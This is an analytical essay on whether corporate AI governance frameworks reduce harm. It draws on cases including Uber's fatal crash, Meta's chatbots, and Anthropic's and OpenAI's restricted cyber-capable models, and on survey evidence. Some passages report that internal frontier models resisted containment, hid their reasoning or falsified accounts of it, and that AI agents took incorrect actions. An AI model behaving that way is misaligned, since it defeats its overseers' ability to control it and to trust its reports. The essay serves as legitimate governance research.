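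Court filings suggest that Meta's child-safety staff objected to the company's plans for romantic chatbots. In January 2026, Reuters reported on the staff's internal messages, which New Mexico had obtained for its lawsuit against Meta. The state alleges that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected their advice. Meta replied that the state had picked documents selectively to give a false picture.

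Meta changed its practice under outside pressure. Two weeks after the Reuters report, with a US senator already investigating, it said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them. In January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

### Uber's test car

Federal investigators examined Uber's fatal self-driving crash more thoroughly than anyone has yet examined the cases above, though it happened long before today's chatbots. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

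The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that the software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. This left Vasquez as the last safeguard, and she was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash.

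The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber filmed its operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage. The previous autumn, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

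The *New York Times* reported days after the crash that some employees had raised safety concerns with managers when Uber removed the second person from its test cars. In December 2018, the technology news site The Information published an email that Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, had sent to executives and lawyers five days before Herzberg's death. He wrote that the cars were routinely in accidents and had been hitting something about every 15,000 miles. He thought Uber could take most of the cars off the road without much harm to its research.

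Uber is a large company and had only five days to respond to Miller's email, so the email is weak evidence that executives meant to ignore him. The earlier objections are stronger evidence, because managers had several months to restore the second operator and didn't. Uber put two people back in each car when it resumed testing in December 2018, and kept the factory-fitted braking switched on.

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Unlike the refund reviewer with two minutes per case, she had some control over what happened, but she alone faced a criminal penalty for a failure that the safety board traced partly to Uber. Her case is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

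### Two models that developers held back

In April 2026, Anthropic changed the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what its own testing found. Logan Graham, who heads the company's red team, the staff who attack its models to find dangers, told Axios that the model was "extremely autonomous" (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). It could find tens of thousands of software flaws that even an expert would struggle to spot, and unlike earlier models, it could also write the code to exploit them.

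Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, its published safety report, that it had withheld the model from general release because of this jump in ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. In June, by its own account, Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

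This counts somewhat against the view that frameworks are mostly for show, because Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model. But it still had users for the restricted version, and it was not losing customers to a less careful rival. Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and also planned to limit access.

The system card states that the decision to restrict the model did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A commenter under the online post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* sets out two ways to read this statement. A critic would say that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release, so Anthropic had to rely on its executives' judgement. A more charitable reader would say that the policy covers different dangers, and that the company was right to act on one it didn't cover. On both readings,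 the evaluation team did its job, but the restriction was at the executives' discretion, so they could also have chosen not to impose it.

The research group Epoch AI later checked whether the alarm was justified. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), it found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear improvement in its ability to find them.

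In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's risk thresholds. It also paused some other model work, and Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their intended goals. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

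On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical level and that it would soon release the model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest hacking abilities. The warning delayed the model and changed what most customers received. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time, saying that much of it dated from 2023, when the dangers were theoretical. That is a fair reason to revise it, but a threshold gives less protection if the company can change it just as a model crosses it. Outsiders would need to compare the old and new versions to see whether this happened.

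### The models that staff doubt anyone can release

A larger warning has not yet led to a clear decision. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some employees think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

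Several of the employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. It also argued that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

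Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not deny that the debates were happening. The concern has also reached top executives, so a better hotline would add little. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment publicly quoted an essay in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

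Anthropic's point about internal models matters because most rules in this area apply at release. In August, the company described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and generating data. It had no plans to sell the model and called it an ordinary exploratory version, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Unreleased models were also behind the attack on Hugging Face. Keeping a model in-house after a warning makes a company's customers safer, but its staff may still give the model a good deal of work and access.

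### Where each warning was lost

A warning can fail because nobody notices the danger, because it falls below the company's threshold, because the people who noticed it lack the authority to act, or because those with authority gain from carrying on. The table applies these four explanations to the cases.

| Case | Who noticed | What decided the outcome | Where the signal was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
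| Tumbler Ridge, original account | Automated system, reviewers and about a dozen staff | The "credible and imminent" rule | Threshold, on OpenAI's account; authority and incentive, on the plaintiffs' |
| Tumbler Ridge, second account | Nobody until after the shooting | No decision | Detection |
| GPT-4o update | Expert testers | Good test scores and users' ratings | Authority, with an incentive to raise daily use |
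| Meta's chatbot standards | Child-safety staff, according to New Mexico's filings | Sign-off by several departments | Threshold; authority too, if the state is right |
| Uber's test car | Some employees and a testing manager | Managers kept one operator per car | Authority beforehand; detection on the night |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's red team | Executives' discretion | Not lost |
| Astra | OpenAI's risk assessment | The "critical" threshold | Not lost, though the delay was short |

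Better detection would have helped in the fewest cases. It might have caught Van Rootselaar's second account, and a more attentive operator might have braked in time to save Herzberg. In the other failures, people inside the company had already noticed something wrong or, at Meta, had seen the offending rule. More spending on monitoring would not have made a company better able to act on what the GPT-4o testers reported.

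The form of the warning seems to matter too. Anthropic's red team and OpenAI's risk assessors had test results and a formal role in the release decision. The GPT-4o testers had only a feeling, and the OpenAI staff who wanted to call the police were judging one person's intentions. Decision-makers may find it easier to set aside a judgement than a measurement, even when the judgement is right. A test for sycophancy would have made the testers' case much stronger. Nobody can run a similar test of whether a teenager means what she writes, so cases like hers depend more on who has the authority to decide.

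Incentives are harder to identify. OpenAI wanted more daily users when it launched the GPT-4o update, and a second operator in each car would have cost Uber money. But OpenAI had no obvious revenue to gain from not calling the police. The plaintiffs say it was protecting its image, while the company cites its users' privacy. Privacy is a real consideration, whatever the court decides about the rest of the case.

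These cases can't show how often warnings work, because a warning that works quietly seldom becomes public. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their own restrictions, but announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises its power. Less dramatic decisions get almost no publicity. Before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the update and kept only the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Some of the rejected versions may have been dangerous, but the public heard only about the version OpenAI released.

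## Whether companies with these frameworks suffer less harm

The cases above became public one at a time, so they can't show whether companies with governance frameworks do better than companies without them. Surveys cover far more companies. In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy and 47% said it had bypassed its governance process for an urgent deployment, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026). Neely (2026) reports in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* that 26% of respondents' companies could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems and 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects.

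Only about four of the 202 companies had no policy, which is too few to compare with the rest, so the 98% and the 36% together aren't proof that policies fail. The 47% is hard to interpret because a company that skipped its process once in a crisis gives the same answer as one that skips it every month.

Neely reports one result that favours the frameworks. Among companies that put AI through a formal assurance review (a check by people who did not build the system), 92% found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions. This is better evidence than the existence of a policy. However, the 92% is a share of companies, not reviews, so a company that found one small fault in 50 reviews counts as much as one that found a serious fault every time. EY also sells assurance, and Jackson and McLain (2026), the executives who wrote up the survey in *AI governance has entered its next phase*,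 lead its AI assurance work. The survey relies on executives' accounts of their own companies.

### Why better-governed companies can report more incidents

Even honest survey answers can make a good framework look harmful. Suppose 100 companies have 10 AI uses each and another 100 have 100 each. Of the heavy users, 80 have a framework, compared with 20 of the light users. Suppose also that a framework cuts the yearly chance that a use causes a harmful incident from 4% to 2%. Companies with a framework notice 90% of their incidents, and the others notice 30%.

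| | 100 companies with a framework | 100 companies without one |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses | 8,200 | 2,800 |
| Actual incidents | 164 | 112 |
| Incidents they notice and report | About 148 | About 34 |
| Actual incidents per 100 uses | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Reported incidents per 100 uses | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The companies with a framework report more than four times as many incidents as those without one, partly because they use nearly three times as much AI. Dividing incidents by the number of uses corrects for the difference in use, but not for these companies' better monitoring, which detects more of the harm that occurs. As a result, a framework that halved the rate of harm would still appear to raise it by 50%.

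Surveys can also make frameworks look more effective than they are. A company with money and competent managers may both adopt a framework and buy better AI. An executive who spent a year building a framework will probably believe that it works.

Incidents can also lead companies to adopt more governance. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In the previous year, 80% had seen an AI incident reach the board or senior leaders, and 40% of those organisations, about a third of the whole sample, changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. A survey the following month would find many newly strengthened frameworks at companies that had recently had an incident.

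Data breaches show a similar pattern. In 2016 Julia Higgs and three colleagues reported that US companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to disclose a breach in a given year. The link came mainly from recently formed committees and weakened as they became established. New committees may find breaches that had gone unnoticed, or boards may set them up when they already expect trouble. Both explanations are much more likely than the committees causing the breaches.

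### Surveys that compare controls with incidents

Unlike the survey of 202 companies, two 2026 surveys compare organisations with stronger and weaker controls. For the first, EY and Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 6% of them, or about 105, had monitoring, detection and recovery in place for most or all of their AI agents. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with these controls said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the rest.

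That gap is probably too large to be chance. It could understate the benefit, since an organisation with poor monitoring may think it stopped everything because it never saw the actions that got past its controls. But each respondent described both the controls and the results, and EY did not ask how serious the problems were. Because 99% of respondents reported at least one agent problem or near miss, the fact that an organisation had one is almost no evidence about its controls.

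The organisations with full controls were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval (54%, compared with 33% of the others). This may be sensible, but the extra freedom can cancel out the safety gain. If better controls cut the share of wrong payments by 40% and the company then lets its agents make twice as many payments, it ends up with 20% more wrong payments. Green made a similar objection to human review, which he thinks encourages agencies to adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject.

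For the second survey, IBM (2026) and Oxford Economics questioned 2,000 technology executives between January and April. Their organisations had an average of 54 incidents involving AI agents in the past year, and about nine of those took more than four hours to contain. IBM found that organisations with controls built into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents, while those relying on manual governance faced more risk as they used more AI.

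IBM didn't say in its announcement whether this means 25% fewer incidents per organisation or per agent. The distinction matters because organisations with built-in controls ran 16 times as many agents as those with manual governance. If they had 25% fewer incidents in total, they had about 95% fewer per agent. If they had 25% fewer per agent, they had 12 times as many in total, and their customers may have been worse off.

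*Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) combines seven features that executives reported, including access controls, activity monitoring and rollback procedures, into a governance maturity score. It counts only the incidents that organisations detected, so the problem in the table above applies here too. The well-governed group also had 18% higher operating margins. Rollback procedures are unlikely to have raised margins by that much, which suggests that these organisations were already richer or better managed. IBM also sells AI and consulting, so it may have a commercial interest in the findings.

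Consultancies often describe such results as if governance had caused them. Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, put survey findings under the heading "Strong governance drives stronger results". The same findings would appear if successful companies had more money to spend on governance.

### What pollution and safety records show

Factories adopted management frameworks decades before companies needed them for AI, and researchers have compared the results with records of pollution and injuries. Fourteen US states required factories using toxic chemicals to study their processes and write a plan for reducing pollution, but did not require them to carry it out. In a 2007 paper, the economist Lori Bennear compared changes in toxic releases at about 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws. Factories under the laws cut their releases by roughly 30% relative to the others,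 although the effect faded after about six years.

This is stronger evidence than any of the AI surveys, because the factories did not volunteer. But the states chose whether to pass the laws, and those that passed them may have been stricter about pollution in other ways. The factories reported their own releases, but federal law required annual reports and made the figures public.

Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, did worse. The US chemical industry's trade association launched it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of good practice, but the programme initially had no compulsory outside audit and no real penalty for breaking the promise. In a 2000 paper, Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined more than 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They found no sign that membership made companies clean up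 faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated in 2013 that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion paper they estimated that it cut accidents by about 70%, from a little over four per 100 plants a year to between one and two. Both estimates depend on statistical assumptions that nobody can fully test.

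If both are right, the same programme reduced one kind of harm but not another. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its staff, while much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours. Similarly, an AI framework could do more to stop bad refunds, which cost the retailer money, than to stop its CV tool from wrongly rejecting applicants.

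Certified management systems are a closer comparison for ISO/IEC 42001 because an outside body audits them. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel studied US workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, an international health and safety management standard. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that injuries and illnesses then fell by a further 20% compared with similar uncertified workplaces. Simply comparing certified and uncertified sites would have combined these two effects. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that US facilities certified to the environmental standard ISO 14001 complied better with air pollution law.

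An outside audit is less useful if the auditor depends on the company for work. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. In a trial with 473 factories, Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of them, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited also cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories normally differ).

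Penalties also matter. California's safety regulator inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries and could fine those that broke the rules. David Levine, Toffel and Johnson reported in 2012 that injuries at the inspected sites fell by 9.4% compared with similar sites that were eligible but not chosen.

### How far this applies to AI

These studies are evidence that management frameworks are not always for show. Merely requiring a plan reduced pollution for several years, and an audited safety system reduced injuries. The studies also give critics some support, because companies could join Responsible Care and get credit for it without cutting their pollution. A corporate AI policy that no outsider checks looks more like Responsible Care than like the state laws.

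The size of the effects probably won't carry over. A factory that studies its use of chemicals may find ways to cut waste and save enough money to cover the cost of the plan. Careful review of refunds may save no more than it costs. Factories also change slowly, whereas IBM's researchers put the average useful life of an AI model at roughly 14 months. A framework that takes two years to build may be designed for systems the company has already replaced.

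The other major difference is that regulators and researchers could look up a factory's toxic releases in a public register and its injuries in government records. Most companies have no duty to publish how many people their AI systems have harmed. If planning laws worked partly because such figures were public, a similar law for AI would be less effective without them.

### What the frameworks cost

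Even a framework that reduces harm may not be worth the time it takes. In June and July 2026, OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, and Sapio Research surveyed 1,200 senior decision-makers at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million. According to EconoTimes, 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the past year. A company with 200 projects would count towards that figure even if only one had been slightly delayed. OneTrust's *Organizations Are Spending Almost 40% More Time on AI Risk YoY* (2025) describes an earlier survey of 1,250 governance executives, in which time spent on AI risk rose by almost 40% in a year.

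These figures don't include how long the delays lasted or how much harm they prevented. If a four-week review postpones a tool that would save £10,000 a week, it costs £40,000 in lost savings plus the reviewers' wages. That is worth paying to stop a tool with a one in ten chance of causing £1 million of damage, but not to check one that summarises meetings. Risk tiers are meant to separate these two kinds of tool, so a company that assigns tiers badly spends more and prevents less harm.

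Delay can also push staff to avoid the process. In the OneTrust survey, EconoTimes reports, 33% of respondents had seen staff turn to unapproved AI when the official route was too slow. More than two-thirds of the executives in IBM's study said business units bypass IT to adopt AI. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company, quoted in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), admitted uploading company information to a personal AI app and said that "blocking access doesn't work".

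Such workarounds can cancel a framework's benefit. Suppose a framework halves the harm from every use that goes through it, but a third of uses bypass it. If those uses are as dangerous as they would have been without a framework, total harm falls by a third instead of a half. If they are twice as dangerous, perhaps because staff hide them and use weaker tools, total harm doesn't fall at all. The 33% in OneTrust's survey is the share of respondents who had seen a workaround, not the share of uses that bypass a framework, so a company would have to estimate the second figure for itself.

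In the survey of 3,600 decision-makers that Pogorelec describes, 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval and control. A company can provide both if it approves low-risk uses in a day and saves its reviewers' time for the others. Grant Thornton argues that central review bodies become overwhelmed and slow the business "without actually reducing risk". The delays are plausible, but showing that central review doesn't reduce risk would require measuring harm.

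### A study that could answer the question

A large company, or preferably a group of companies, could measure the effect by introducing a framework in different business units at different times. Suppose 40 units adopt the same framework over 12 months. Researchers randomly choose eight to start immediately, eight to start after three months, and so on until all 40 have it. In each period, they compare the units that have started with those still waiting. If a supplier releases a better model halfway through, both groups get it, so the improvement doesn't count as an effect of the framework.

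The lottery prevents cautious units from choosing to start first. Managers may also accept it more easily than a trial in which some units never get the framework. To learn which part of the framework works, the researchers could hold a second lottery. Some units would get only the policy, forms and risk tiers, while others would also get extra time for reviewers and an auditor whom the researchers assign and pay. If the first group did no better than the units still waiting, the critics would be right about paper policies.

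The researchers should measure both detection and harm. To measure detection, they would plant the same mix of errors in every unit, including those still waiting for the framework, and block any that a reviewer approved. To measure harm, people outside the company would recheck a random sample of decisions without knowing which units had the framework. The researchers should draw this sample from all decisions on refunds, loans or job applications, because a sample from the AI inventory would miss harm from unregistered tools. The sample must include refusals as well as approvals. Complaints to an ombudsman would provide a second count that the company doesn't control.

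The table shows roughly how many cases each group would need to give the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual level of statistical significance.

| Outcome | Without the framework | With it | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 40% | 60% | About 95 |
| Harmful decisions, if the framework halves them | 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
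| Harmful decisions, if it cuts them by a quarter | 2% | 1.5% | About 10,800 |
| Serious injuries, if it halves them | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | About 4.7 million |

These figures assume that every case is independent. Decisions within one unit tend to resemble each other, so a real study would need more cases. Still, one large company could test within a few months whether its framework improves detection, and several companies together could test whether frameworks reduce common harms. No trial of this kind could show whether a framework prevents rare disasters, so companies would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether staff can switch a system off during an unannounced drill.

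The researchers should also record how much AI each unit uses and how much it lets the systems do alone. Otherwise, they could find less harm per decision but miss that total harm rose because managers trusted the framework and automated more. Counting delayed projects too would let them weigh any reduction in harm against the delays.

A single company has little reason to publish a result showing that its framework does nothing. A regulator would have more reason, and so would an insurer that covers many companies, since the insurer pays for some of the harm. Before the first unit started, the researchers would need an agreement giving them the right to publish whatever they found.

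The EU's AI Act may provide a rougher test when its duties for deployers start in December 2027. Systems already in service by then will mostly be exempt, so researchers could compare CV-sorting tools that employers installed shortly before the date with those installed shortly after. But employers know the date in advance, and if those with the weakest oversight hurry to install their tools before it, the exempt group will do worse even if the law has no effect.
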